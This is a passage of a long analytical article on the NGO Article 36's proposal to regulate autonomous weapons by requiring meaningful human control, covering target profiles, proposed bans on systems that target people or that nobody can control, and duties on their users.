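# Article 36's proposal to regulate autonomous weapons by requiring human control

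## Why Article 36 asked states to start from human control

Article 36 is a British non-governmental organisation that works on law and policy to prevent harm from weapons. Autonomous weapons can select and attack targets without further action by a person. Since 2013, Article 36 has urged governments to regulate them by first agreeing what human control the use of force requires. In 2019 it outlined a treaty based on this approach. The treaty would cover a broad category of weapons that apply force based on sensor data. It would ban those that target people and those that nobody can meaningfully control, and impose duties on users of the rest.

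The NGO is named after article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires each state to check whether a new weapon would be lawful to use. Governments carry out these reviews themselves, and some, including the British government, do not publish the results. The NGO helped found the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of NGOs launched in 2013.

Article 36 has mainly addressed its proposal to the states that meet in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty that bans or restricts particular weapons. These states first discussed autonomous weapons at an informal meeting in May 2014. Since 2017 the formal talks have taken place in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS. The CCW works by consensus, so a single state can block a rule or hold out for a weaker one.

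International humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, already applies to anyone who uses an autonomous weapon. Three of its rules matter most here. Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and to attack only combatants and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker expects it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage. The rule on precautions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to verify the target, choose means that limit civilian harm, and cancel or suspend the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

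### From a ban to a question

In March 2012 the NGO Article 36 called for a ban on fully autonomous armed robots. *Killer Robots*, its April 2013 paper on British policy, made that ban part of a wider demand for a rule of international law that would keep individual attacks under "meaningful human control". The rule would be a positive obligation, meaning that it would set out what users must do. A ban would follow from it, because nobody could lawfully attack with a weapon that made such control impossible.

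Article 36 asked for "meaningful" human control because of a gap in the British position. A defence minister, Lord Astor of Hever, had promised the House of Lords that weapons would always remain under human control. But the Ministry of Defence had written in a 2011 doctrine note that an aircraft which reports targets to a supervisor was "only a small technical step" from one that fires based on its own sensors. The ministry thought this could be entirely legal, provided the controlling system properly assessed the principles of IHL. Article 36 called the policy confused. A promise of "human control" alone excludes very little because, as Article 36 also observed, a person would set some parameters of the mission even for a fully autonomous weapon.

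The ministry had described distinction and proportionality as problems that would be hard for a machine to solve. Article 36 thought this misunderstood the law, because no formula fixes the point at which civilian harm becomes excessive, and the proportionality rule requires a person to make a moral judgement. It therefore listed three requirements for human control: adequate information about the target, its surroundings and the likely effects; a positive action by a person to start the attack; and accountability for the outcome. When ministers replied that existing law was sufficient, Article 36 argued that if Britain thought fully autonomous weapons were unlawful, it should support a treaty that made this explicit, and if it thought them lawful, the case for a new rule was even stronger.

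*The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), by the UN's disarmament institute, UNIDIR, credited the NGO Article 36 with coining "meaningful human control". The phrase is probably older. Amoroso and Tamburrini's *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?* (2019) points to an earlier use by a writer named Adams in 2001–02, but credits Article 36 with putting the idea at the centre of the debate.

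In November 2013, as CCW states were deciding whether to take up autonomous weapons, Article 36 recast its demand for human control as a question. In *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems*, it asked delegates what "constitutes meaningful human control over individual attacks". It focused on individual attacks because IHL requires commanders to make legal judgements about each one. It proposed that states start by examining weapons they already owned, such as the sensor-fused shell. A gun crew fires this shell over a chosen area, where it searches for a signature such as the heat of a combat vehicle's engine. It strikes the first object that matches, which might be a lorry or a school bus. The commander does not pick the individual target but still controls where the shell searches and for how long, and someone has decided beforehand what it searches for. If the area is small and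 the time short, the commander can know what else is there. Article 36 argued that states that could not explain how they controlled such weapons had no basis for giving assurances about more advanced ones.

At the first CCW meeting on autonomous weapons, Article 36 called on states to negotiate an explicit legal requirement of meaningful human control over individual attacks (Boillot, 2014, *Remarks to the CCW on autonomous weapons systems, 13 May 2014*).

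### The argument of April 2016

Article 36 set out its reasoning most fully in *Key elements of meaningful human control*, a background paper that its managing partner, Richard Moyes, prepared for a CCW meeting in April 2016. The NGO began from two premises. First, people broadly consider it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. Second, a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates they should, without understanding what is happening, does not exercise control in any substantive sense. Article 36 concluded that the use of force requires human control and that this control must be substantial. It uses "meaningful" to name that threshold, which states still have to define.

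The claim about a machine with no control at all reports a widely shared opinion, and few governments have wished to dispute it. The button case matters more to the argument because it shows that a person can be present without being in control. But a person can also rely on a machine's data and still be in control. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015), by two analysts at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, describes a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft too distant to see. Sensors and computers supply everything the pilot knows about the target, and a computer guides the missile. It argues that the pilot is in control because he or she weighs that information together with knowledge of the weapon and the situation, and judges whether the shot is lawful. The person in the button case lacks control because he or she makes no such judgement.

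After discussing the threshold, Article 36 turned to four elements through which people exercise control. One is that the technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent. This means users can expect it to respond in certain ways, it is not prone to failure and fails safely when it does, and its operators can understand how it works.

Those who plan an attack also need accurate information about the outcome they want, the weapon, and the place where it will operate. They have to know which objects the weapon will treat as targets (its target profile) and how it will apply force, since a large explosive warhead endangers bystanders whom a narrowly focused charge would spare. Article 36 argued that, in environments of equal complexity, a weapon that operates over a larger area or for longer is less predictable, and its user has less control over it. The comparison assumes equal complexity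 because a commander may understand a wide stretch of sea better than a much smaller piece of land.

The next element is timely human judgement and action, with a potential for timely intervention. Someone must assess the information and choose to activate the weapon while the information is still current. It becomes outdated as people enter or leave the area, or as the commander's aims change, so a weapon that runs for a long time may need a way to stop it. The final element is accountability, which extends beyond the commander to the people who produce and maintain the technology and those who supply the information.

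Horowitz and Scharre reached a similar list by asking how armed forces control the weapons they use now: informed and conscious decisions, enough information to judge whether an attack is lawful, and weapons and operators prepared by testing and training. Neither analyst was committed to a ban, so their closeness to Article 36 is a point in favour of its elements. They were much more critical of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics that wanted commanders to have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and a means of calling off any attack. They noted that soldiers have lacked such awareness since at least the invention of the catapult, and that a stone cannot be recalled once launched. They preferred Article 36's requirement of "adequate" information, though it fits existing practice partly because it doesn't specify how much information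 is enough.

### Why not define autonomy first?

A treaty usually begins by defining what it regulates, and "autonomous weapon" proved very hard to define. Autonomy comes in degrees, and designers can build it into some functions of a weapon and not others. A machine may navigate by itself but leave every targeting decision to a person, or select its own targets but need constant help to move. Governments also have an interest in how the term is defined, since the rules won't cover a weapon that falls outside the definition. The US Department of Defense counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The British Ministry of Defence reserved the word for systems able to understand "higher-level intent". Amoroso and Tamburrini remark that this definition places autonomous weapons in some undetermined technological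 future.

In April 2018, four years into the talks, delegates still disagreed about how to describe the weapons they were discussing. The Group of Governmental Experts on LAWS's *Chair's summary of the discussion* (2018) lists four approaches. Some delegates held that existing weapons were not under discussion, while others held that the systems in question already existed. They also disagreed about whether a weapon had to be lethal to count, and whether it had to be capable of learning.

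Article 36 reasoned in 2016 that people worry about autonomy because it removes a human role, so states should first describe that role and then check any technology, present or hypothetical, against the description. Governments with quite different hopes for military robotics could take part, and nobody would have to predict what machines will be able to do or decide where automatic systems end and autonomous ones begin. The NGO offered a working definition of lethal autonomous weapons systems as those that have elements of autonomy and lack "the necessary forms of human control". On its own this is circular, because no one can apply it until states have decided which forms are necessary. The circularity was deliberate, since it would have made human control the main subject of the talks.

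Article 36's approach gained some support. At the 2018 session, several delegations said that policy should drive definitions, not the reverse. But some of the disagreement shifted to how to describe the human role. The Group of Governmental Experts on LAWS ended its discussion of that role with a list of candidate terms, which included six qualifiers (among them "meaningful", "appropriate" and "sufficient") and eight nouns (among them "control", "judgment", "supervision" and "participation"). In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published by Just Security in July 2026, Noah Tan still named disagreement over how to define these weapons as a major reason for the lack of an international agreement.

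### Is "meaningful" too vague?

Horowitz and Scharre warned early on that without a clear definition, the phrase "meaningful human control" would at best shift the debate to what "meaningful" means. It could become an "empty platitude" that appears to resolve the issue, and if states wrote it into an agreement without defining it, bad policy might follow.

Article 36 replied that the critics had misunderstood the adjective's purpose, which is only to signal that states must define the control they want. Until they do, it said, "appropriate", "effective", "sufficient" and "necessary" are as vague as "meaningful". The NGO preferred "meaningful" because it is general, while "appropriate" depends on context, and because it suggests human meaning rather than a bureaucratic or technical check. UNIDIR added a better argument, that states already apply terms that IHL treaties leave undefined, such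 as "unnecessary suffering".

This is a convincing defence of a heading for negotiations, but a weaker defence of a legal duty, which Boillot had asked for in 2014, because somebody must eventually decide whether a particular commander has complied. An undefined term can also hide a disagreement. The Cove, a professional development site of the Australian Army, reported in 2026 that British defence doctrine now refers to meaningful human control, to be achieved through "context-appropriate human involvement". Britain has thus adopted the word "meaningful" while keeping the flexibility that Article 36 objected to.

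The main rival to Article 36's wording is American and slightly older. The US policy on autonomy in weapons, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), was first issued in November 2012 and called for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The January 2023 revision, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), kept the same phrase. Neither version explains what level is appropriate or who decides, as Human Rights Watch (2023) complained. The United States has said it left this open deliberately because the right level varies with the circumstances. Tan reported in July 2026 that the White House had ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days.

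The American phrase is therefore no more precise than Article 36's, and to that extent Article 36's reply succeeds. But the two differ in substance. The directive says weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise judgement, whereas Article 36 wants people to exercise control in every attack. A commander can exercise judgement once, before launch, and have no further influence, while "control" suggests some power to act on a judgement afterwards. Article 36 would also have states set the standard together, but the United States keeps that decision for itself.

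On 10 June 2026 the US Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that systems would have to allow operators to supervise them and include ways to intervene or terminate, fail-safes for manual control, adequate monitoring data, and records of how they selected targets. Much of this overlaps with Article 36's 2016 elements, which supports the NGO's view that the choice of adjective, here "appropriate", matters less than the requirements that define it. However, the same committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

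A list of elements does not establish how much of each is enough. As early as 2014, UNIDIR asked how a commander could keep control when the enemy jams communications, or when machines on both sides act faster than people can follow. Article 36 described another hard case, in which a commander may reasonably send a weapon against a group of fighting vehicles in a confined area that he or she knows well. If the vehicles spread out, the commander knows less and less about what surrounds each of them, and at some distance a legal assessment of the attack stops being reasonable. The NGO conceded that neither existing law nor its own four elements set that distance.

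## Which weapons the 2019 proposal covers

On 26 March 2019, Richard Moyes delivered Article 36's *Statement on human control to the UN discussions on autonomous weapons* (2019) to the GGE. He discussed two expressions that other delegations had used that morning. "Control by design" concerns how a weapon functions in the abstract, while "control in use" depends on the circumstances in which a commander activates the weapon.

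Moyes discusses weapons that compare sensor readings with a stored description of a target. When the two match, the weapon applies force to the approximate source of the readings. The person who activates it therefore does not know exactly where or when it will strike, which makes control difficult. Good design can help, since the commander needs a target description that is understandable and stays fixed after activation. But the commander can judge the likely results only if the weapon also works within a limited area and time.

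The anti-personnel landmine shows why good design is not enough. Its trigger is easy to understand, but the mine stays active long after the soldiers who laid it have left. Moyes, who once worked in mine clearance, called it an early precursor of autonomous weapons in a podcast Article 36 recorded in March 2021.

### Sensor, analysis, force

Moyes expanded the statement into *Target profiles*, a discussion paper that Article 36 published in August 2019. He described a "sensor-analysis-force process" in which sensors produce data about the surroundings, a machine analyses the data, and the weapon applies force at a particular time and place if the result meets certain conditions. The process runs within an "envelope" of time and space, and nobody intervenes between the sensor reading and the use of force. The analysis can be very simple, as in a pressure mine, where a spring does it.

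The paper contrasts two ways of aiming. With a traditional gun, artillery shell or bomb, the commander decides that the target is at a certain place and applies force at that "where and when". The target can be anything that has a location, so the weapon needs no model of it. Even if the intelligence is wrong, the shell misses or a computer helps with the aiming, a person has still decided where and when to apply force.

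Other weapons apply force to a "what". People specify a kind of object in advance, and the sensors determine where and when the weapon strikes. Moyes borrowed this contrast from the researcher Heather Roff, who drew it at a CCW meeting in 2016. Weapons that apply force to a "what" include landmines, naval mines, some guided missiles, missile defences and sensor-fused anti-armour weapons. They let commanders attack objects without knowing their position, keep an area under threat for a long time, or react faster than a person could.

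Some missiles fit neither description. Nobody sets the exact point of impact for a missile that chases a moving aircraft, but an operator may have chosen the radar signal it follows. Moyes put such weapons in a separate category because a person has assessed the sensor data. The weapon in Horowitz and Scharre's fighter pilot example would belong in this category if the pilot had selected the distant aircraft on the radar.

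### The profile and the intended target

A weapon that applies force to a kind of target needs a target profile, the set of conditions under which it will strike. At least some of these conditions are sensor readings, such as weight, heat shape, sound or radar signature. Moyes argued that a profile always approximates what people intend to hit, because designers have to translate an idea like "enemy tank" into terms sensors can register.

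Mines are his simplest example. A typical anti-personnel mine explodes under a weight of more than 10 kg. It is meant for enemy soldiers, but civilians, animals and vehicles also match the profile. An anti-vehicle mine might require more than 150 kg, and its profile is narrower because fewer things press that hard. *Target profiles and labels* (Minor, Moyes and Sohrabi, 2021) puts the usual figure for anti-vehicle mines lower, at perhaps 30 to 50 kg or more.

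Even a 150 kg threshold does not reliably separate vehicles from people. Moyes cited research that sports scientists at Loughborough University did for the NGO Landmine Action, reported in the *New Statesman* in 2002. They found that a skipping child can easily exert a downward force above that threshold, because a landing foot briefly presses down with several times the body's weight and the mine reacts only to force. States had already argued about such thresholds in talks on anti-vehicle mines with sensitive fuses. Moyes took this as evidence that they could regulate a weapon through its profile.

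Like the sensor-fused shell in Article 36's 2013 paper, a munition that seeks engine heat may strike civilian vehicles as well as armoured ones. Moyes thought it "wholly unsatisfactory" for a commander to plead ignorance of this afterwards. That knowledge has to come from testing, and tests on armoured vehicles alone will not show what else the munition detects.

Suppose that 4 military and 12 civilian vehicles are in the search area, that all of them match the profile equally well, and that the munition is equally likely to strike any of them. A single strike then hits a military vehicle with probability 4/(4 + 12) = 1/4 and a civilian vehicle with probability 3/4. A more reliable sensor would not help, because the munition is already working as designed. A smaller search area might help. If it contained 4 military vehicles and 1 civilian vehicle, the probability of hitting a military vehicle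 would rise to 4/5. More strikes would increase the danger to civilians. If the weapon struck two different vehicles among the original 16, the probability of hitting at least one civilian vehicle would be 1 − (4/16 × 3/15) = 19/20.

Moyes argued in general terms that when a weapon strikes only once, each additional civilian vehicle reduces the chance of any military gain. In a judgement of proportionality, civilian vehicles therefore both raise the expected harm and lower the expected advantage.

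A narrower profile would reduce these errors, but a tank at an odd angle or in the shade of a tree might no longer match it. Minor and colleagues pointed out that such munitions can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and that armies do not want them to fall to the ground unused because a real tank looked slightly unusual. Designers therefore have a reason to keep profiles fairly general. The size of the mismatch varies between profiles, though. According to Article 36, few other objects would match a profile built on the acoustic signatures of individual enemy ships.

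Some participants in the Geneva talks proposed programming exceptions instead, so that a weapon might attack anything that matches the profile unless it also detects, say, an ambulance nearby. Moyes objected that under IHL people and objects are presumed civilian in case of doubt, whereas an exception protects only what the sensors can recognise. Civilians would have to make themselves recognisable, and many vehicles that serve as ambulances carry no clear markings. He also feared that commanders would rely on the exception and attack in places they would otherwise have avoided. He was less worried about a ship's missile defence that stops firing when an aircraft crosses its line of fire, provided the crew does not relax its supervision. His fear about how people would use such a feature does not show that the feature itself would do harm.

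### A definition by function

Article 36's November 2019 policy note, *Autonomy in weapons systems*, proposes regulating systems that apply force based on sensor data when no person has evaluated the data or set the time and place of the strike. The NGO left the formal wording of this definition to treaty negotiators. It had earlier urged states not to wait for a definition of autonomy itself.

Anyone who knows how a weapon works can apply this test, so it is a clear improvement on the NGO's circular working definition of 2016. States can use it to agree on which weapons they are discussing, even if they disagree about how much control to require.

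The test is about a process, so the same equipment can meet it in one use and not in another. Article 36's *Considerations on the development of an international legal instrument on autonomous weapons* (2024), a submission to the UN Secretary-General, gives the example of an armed drone. The drone is part of an autonomous weapons system if a separate computer and sensor system directs it, but not if an operator directs it against a specific target. A weapon can also meet the test without using artificial intelligence (AI).

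Article 36 also declined to separate "automatic" from "autonomous" weapons. Some states considered the difference fundamental because automatic weapons behave more predictably. In *Target profiles*, Moyes agreed that predictability matters. But he noted that these states applied both labels to weapons that use the sensor-analysis-force process, and were trying to divide a category they had not yet described. Under his approach, states would first agree on the whole category and then decide which weapons in it are too unpredictable to allow.

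### Is the category too broad?

Several governments wanted to discuss a much narrower range of weapons. In April 2018 France and Germany jointly told the GGE that it should discuss only fully autonomous weapons, "which do not exist to date". In March 2019 Germany described such a weapon as one that assesses a changing situation without any pre-defined goals and reasons about how best to proceed. Switzerland took the opposite view, arguing in August 2018 that a weapon could be simple and "unintelligent" in design but highly autonomous in its critical functions of selecting and attacking targets.

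Moyes suspected that some states feared restrictions on weapons they already owned. He argued that the hazards arise whenever people encode a target without knowing where or when force will occur, so they are not limited to futuristic machines. He also pointed out that the broader category includes the weapons Germany described, because a weapon that sets its own goals would in effect write its own target profiles. The dispute was therefore about the simpler weapons that Germany's description left out. A treaty limited to the weapons that France and Germany had in mind would not have covered any weapon that an army possessed in 2018.

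The November 2019 note responded more directly to the criticism that the category was too broad. Most weapons in the category would be subject to duties on their development and use rather than banned, and a treaty can impose such duties only on weapons it covers.

Some states told the GGE that "defensive" systems should be excluded altogether. In its 2024 submission, Article 36 said that missile defences such as Iron Dome and Aegis fall within the category but that a treaty should not prohibit them. Operators can understand what will trigger these systems and control where and for how long they run, and the systems target incoming weapons, not people. Moyes had told the House of Lords Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee much the same in 2023. He was more concerned about the HAROP, a loitering munition that can fly over an area for a long time in search of matching targets,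 and placed it "on the boundaries" of what Article 36 would accept.

This reply addresses the fear of a ban, but duties can also burden states. *Target profiles* suggests a possible rule against using a weapon where civilian and military objects both match its profile and are mixed together, and notes that some states may already own weapons that raise this problem. Any such states had an interest in a narrower definition. The burden would be lighter for missile defences, where Article 36 believes current practice already meets the proposed duties.

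The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes IHL, supports a similarly broad category. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) also uses target profiles in its definition, which includes mines, sensor-fused munitions, certain loitering munitions and close-in defences against missiles. The paper reports that armed forces use most autonomous weapons only where civilians are absent, and that a human operator supervises almost all of them in real time. This supports Article 36's claim about missile defences, although the ICRC treats mines, which it calls "unsophisticated" autonomous weapons, as an exception.

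Article 36's test covers mines that explode in response to a sensor reading, because it does not depend on whether a weapon selects its target. Whether mines count as autonomous weapons is still disputed. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the international lawyer Aurel Sari (2026) argues that they fall outside the usual definitions because a mine reacts to a stimulus without choosing between alternatives. That is a reasonable reading of a definition that requires a weapon to "select" its target.

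By 2026 the GGE was debating where to draw the line among existing weapons. The chair's draft of 5 June 2026, as Sari quotes it, describes a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention by its operator. A system still counts if people have determined the characteristics of its targets in advance, but not if those who plan or carry out the attack determine "the specific target or group of targets". This definition is not limited to future systems. At the March session, some delegations had warned that an earlier version could cover homing missiles and other fire-and-forget weapons that armed forces can use lawfully.

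The exclusion resembles Moyes's 2019 exclusion of missiles that follow a signal chosen by an operator, but the words "group of targets" may make it wider. If a commander designates a column of vehicles and a munition then picks one by its engine heat, the draft might exclude the weapon. Article 36's test would probably include it, because no person evaluated the heat reading that led to the strike.

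### Systems that recommend targets

The proposal does not cover guns and bombs aimed at a chosen place, or missiles that follow an object an operator has selected. It also excludes decision-support systems, which analyse data and recommend targets but leave at least one decision to a person before any force is used. Sari cites the American Project Maven, which detects and classifies objects in video and satellite images, and the Israeli system Habsora, which reportedly cross-references telephone, image and location data to suggest targets. Sometimes the operator of such a system has a real choice, but in other cases the operator may do little more than confirm the suggestion.

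This creates a difficulty for Article 36, because the person in its 2016 button example has no real control, yet that person's approval may be enough to take a system out of the 2019 category. In the March 2021 podcast, Elizabeth Minor, an adviser to the NGO, said that its proposed ban on targeting people did not cover cases where a machine recognises human targets and a person reviews them, "no matter how inadequate that might be". The boundary is easy to apply partly because it does not depend on the quality of the review.

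Article 36 has since tried to address decision-support systems in other ways. At the GGE in August 2024, it accepted that these systems fall outside the definition of autonomous weapons. But its *No reason to delay negotiations* (2024) also cited reports that their use was already contributing to serious civilian harm. It challenged the states that promote "responsible use" of military AI in other forums to set out their criteria and apply them to current practice.

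Anna Turek proposed a way to bring some of these systems into the same treaty. According to Article 36's *Sensor-based targeting systems*, her undated paper would define an autonomous weapon as one that applies force automatically on the basis of a "sensor-based targeting system". The treaty would regulate this targeting system as a component, even when it only makes suggestions to a human operator, so an army could not escape the rules just by adding an approval step. The proposal best fits systems built around sensors, and its application to software that draws mainly on telephone records is less clear.

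The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, SIPRI (2025), distinguishes three responses: including AI decision-support systems in the existing talks on autonomous weapons, starting a separate process, or taking no specific approach. Turek's idea fits the first. In March 2026 Article 36 moved closer to a separate set of rules. In *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, Guyot and Moyes (2026) called on states to stop using AI-driven systems as a basis for target recommendations until international rules are in place. This goes further than Article 36's position on missile defences, which would allow them to stay in use while states negotiate.

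Guyot and Moyes want the rules to give people a right to keep their personal data out of targeting systems, and to require states to disclose which AI targeting functions they use and what harm results. They also want the rules to prevent AI from being the "primary basis" for life-and-death decisions. States would have to decide how much independent judgement a person must add before a machine's recommendation is no longer the primary basis, much as they would have to decide what makes human control "meaningful".

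## What the proposal would ban and what it would require

Article 36 would ban some of the weapons its proposal covers and regulate the use of the rest. Its November 2019 note outlines these rules but does not draft them. Richard Moyes, who wrote the note, introduced it in a short post, *A structure for regulating 'autonomy' in weapons systems* (2019), where he said that states could adopt the structure before agreeing on what autonomy or even human control is.

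### The ban on targeting people

Article 36's proposal would prohibit all systems that use sensors to identify people as targets. The ban depends on whether the target profile represents people, so it would cover a sentry gun that fires at human shapes but not a munition that seeks the engine heat of tanks, even if the munition kills their crews. A skipping child can set off some anti-vehicle mines, though they are not designed to target people, and the proposed wording does not settle whether that makes them illegal.

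Maya Brehm, who had earlier researched the law on autonomous weapons at the Geneva Academy, gives the reasons for the ban in *Targeting people*, which Article 36 published in November 2019. Her most practical worry is that the weapon will attack the wrong person. Under IHL, an attacker may target members of the enemy's forces, but civilians only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Nobody may attack soldiers who are surrendering or whose wounds have left them defenceless. Brehm doubts that sensors can detect these differences, which depend on context. A rifle, even combined with clothing, gestures and location, does not prove that the person holding it is a lawful target.

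She compares such weapons to American "signature strikes", drone attacks on groups of men whose identities are unknown but who fit a pattern associated with terrorism. Although people intervene before and during every strike, critics argue that the patterns are a poor match for the legal categories and leave civilian men of military age less protected than other civilians.

Brehm argues that an army would shift the burden of proof if it relied on clearing people from an area before using the weapon there. Despite the legal presumption of civilian status, anyone who strayed into the area would in effect have to show that they were not a target. She sees the same danger in giving medical staff tags that sensors can read. The law protects medics whether or not they wear an emblem, but a medic without a tag might lose that protection in practice.

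This objection does not entirely rule out clearing civilians from an area, because states already rely on doing so. A protocol to the CCW allows certain landmines only inside marked and fenced areas that soldiers monitor, so that civilians stay out. Article 36 suggests excluding civilians as one condition for using weapons whose profiles match both civilian and military objects. It also points out that fences decay and that the soldiers who monitor them may have to flee while the mines stay active. A weapon that switched itself off after an hour would avoid much of that problem. But clearing civilians from an area does not protect soldiers who have stopped fighting, because a weapon that fires at any human shape will also fire at a soldier with his hands up.

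Better recognition technology might solve that problem. Brehm dismisses such ideas as "imaginary techno-fixes", because applying the law means judging particular circumstances, and she does not think a computation can do that. Her main example is the "ethical governor", software that the roboticist Ronald Arkin and his colleagues proposed to constrain a weapon's use of lethal force. Her reply is fair to anyone who relies on a machine that does not exist, but if tests showed that a machine recognised surrender more reliably than soldiers under fire, the argument from error would start to support using the machine.

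Brehm's deeper objection, which would hold at any error rate, is that a profile written in advance removes a commander's choice to spare a lawful target before anyone has considered the person it will be applied to. Commanders may make that choice, and she argues that under IHL they are expected to keep exercising that discretion. Afterwards, nobody may be able to explain why a particular person died, except by saying that the sensor data matched the profile. She also argues that this process treats people as objects and denies their dignity, whether they are civilians or soldiers.

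One difficulty is that artillery also kills soldiers whom the gunners never see. Someone decided to fire at that place and time, but did not consider each victim either. IHL also lets armies attack soldiers simply because they belong to the enemy's forces. In *Defending the Boundary* (2017), Brehm herself accepted that this leaves some room to use autonomous weapons lawfully in war. She found extremely little room under human rights law, which requires a justification for using force against each individual.

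The ban is therefore mainly a moral choice that goes beyond existing law. Article 36 largely agrees, and recommends defending the ban on the grounds that reducing people to data points is wrong and that machines that kill people this way would be bad for society. States have made comparable choices before, such as when they banned blinding laser weapons and anti-personnel mines. If states reject this ban, Article 36 proposes that they at least prohibit profiles based on age, race or gender. IHL does not explicitly rule out using such profiles to identify combatants in wars between states.

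### The ban on systems nobody can control

Article 36 would also ban systems too complex for anyone to meaningfully control. One example is a weapon whose target profile comes from machine learning, in which software derives the profile from sample data instead of following a description that a person wrote. The commander may know that the weapon is supposed to find tanks, but not which features of the sensor data it responds to. *Target profiles* warns that an object that triggers a false match may not look anything like the intended target to a human. A commander who knows that a munition seeks engine heat can predict that it may strike a lorry, but such predictions become very difficult if nobody knows which features the profile uses.

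The proposal does not ban machine learning as such, and how much of it would be banned depends on what a commander has to understand about the weapon. In *Target profiles*, Moyes conceded that a commander need not know the exact sensor values that trigger a strike, as long as testing has established what the weapon will attack in practice. A learned profile might meet that standard if engineers had tested it on enough different objects. But the November note asks states whether it is acceptable for users not to know which physical characteristics the weapon will identify as a target, and gives neural networks as an example. If states decide it is not, the proposal would ban most learned profiles.

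*Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* reports that armed forces already use some loitering munitions that recognise targets with the help of computer vision, usually with human approval. This approval keeps a munition outside Article 36's category. If armed forces stopped requiring it, the munition's legality would depend on which standard of understanding states had adopted.

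Another example is a weapon whose target profile changes after activation without a commander's approval. A commander who judged an attack lawful on the basis of one profile has made no judgement about its replacement. Armies could still load new profiles between uses, provided they had approved them and the commander understood them. This rule would be easier to apply than the one on machine learning, because engineers can check whether software can alter a profile during use. It would also cover weapons that set their own goals, which Germany's foreign minister had urged states to ban.

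### Duties on the use of other weapons

Article 36 would require users of the weapons it would not ban to understand them, including which civilian objects match their target profiles. Users would also have to limit the area and duration of each use so that they can make the judgements international humanitarian law requires.

These limits apply only to the search for targets. A drone might travel hundreds of kilometres with its targeting function switched off and then search one valley for ten minutes. A self-destruct mechanism or a way for the operator to stop the weapon also limits how long the search can last.

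*Target profiles* suggests a further duty to keep the delay between the commander's judgement and the strike short enough that the judgement remains relevant. Suppose a commander approves a ten-minute search of a stretch of road, but the weapon begins it three days later. Although the area is small and the search is short, refugees may have reached the road in the meantime. The ICRC had made a similar point to the GGE in March 2019, saying that the assumptions behind an attack must remain valid until it takes place.

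The paper also suggests that users should control the number of strikes in each attack. Suppose that, in the earlier example of 4 military and 12 civilian vehicles, the weapon strikes 4 different vehicles at random. Since 12 of the 16 vehicles are civilian, it hits 4 × 12/16 = 3 civilian vehicles on average. The probability that it hits only military vehicles is 4/16 × 3/15 × 2/14 × 1/13, or 1 in 1,820.

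Allowing fewer strikes would help because a person would get to decide again sooner. The weapon would be no more accurate, and would still hit three civilian vehicles on average for every military one. But if the commander authorised one strike at a time, could see the result, and stopped after the first mistake, the attack would hit at most one civilian vehicle.

The November note mentions the delay and the number of strikes only in Article 36's questions to states, not in its outline of the duties. They are therefore less clearly part of the proposal than the limits on area and duration.

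None of these duties sets a numerical limit. Moyes thought that numerical limits on strikes or explosive force would perhaps inevitably be arbitrary, and that general principles were better at this stage because the category includes such different weapons. But states have sometimes agreed on numbers for a narrower class of weapon. For example, the Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts certain sensor-fused weapons partly because they contain only a few submunitions.

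Without numerical limits, the duty is to limit the area and duration enough for commanders to fulfil their legal obligations. Commanders would be the first to judge whether they had met this duty. A commander who believed a week-long search was lawful would probably also believe it met the duty.

### How large can an attack be?

Article 36 derives these duties from Additional Protocol I. The protocol's rules on precautions apply to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", who must be people because machines have no legal obligations. An attack must also have a specific military objective, and striking it must offer a military advantage in the circumstances at the time. In its 2016 paper on human control, Article 36 concluded that a person must judge each attack in its own circumstances. A machine, however accurate, therefore may not go from one attack to the next without a new human judgement.

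A single attack can include several strikes on several targets. But without a limit on its size, a commander could approve a month of strikes across a whole province as one attack. The expected military advantage might outweigh the expected civilian harm overall, even though some strikes were unlawful and the commander had considered none of them separately. Article 36 feared that autonomous weapons would gradually broaden what counts as an attack in this way, until a commander's judgement no longer protected anyone.

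The premise that only people can apply the law has wide support. The US Department of Defense's *Law of War Manual*, which Brehm cites, also says that the rules on attacks impose obligations on people, not weapons. Whether this premise leads to limits on area and duration is more open to dispute. The protocol defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary" and sets no maximum size. A government could argue that one careful judgement at launch is enough for a long search. It could add that the duty to cancel an attack applies only once it becomes apparent that the attack is unlawful, so the law does not oblige anyone to keep watching.

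In 2017, Brehm took the stricter view that people must exercise continuous, or at least frequent, control over every attack and limit each attack in space and time. Her study supports Article 36's position but is not fully independent, since Moyes commented on a draft. Article 36 had also conceded, in its 2016 example of the scattering vehicles, that the law sets no clear limit. Its argument is therefore more convincing as a reason to adopt a new rule than as an account of existing law.

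Other writers would put the human decision earlier. *Meaningful human command* (2023) explores "advance control directives", instructions that people would prepare before deploying an autonomous system. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), a different paper, argues that it seems paradoxical to deploy autonomous systems and then restrict them to meet requirements for human control.

Directives of this kind could specify an area and a duration, so they fit much of Article 36's proposal. They fit less well with a duty to keep the delay short, because circumstances may change after people write the directives. The complaint about restrictions is strongest for weapons that must search widely while out of contact. It is weaker for missile defences, which are useful even when they protect a small area and run for a short time.

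### Is existing law enough?

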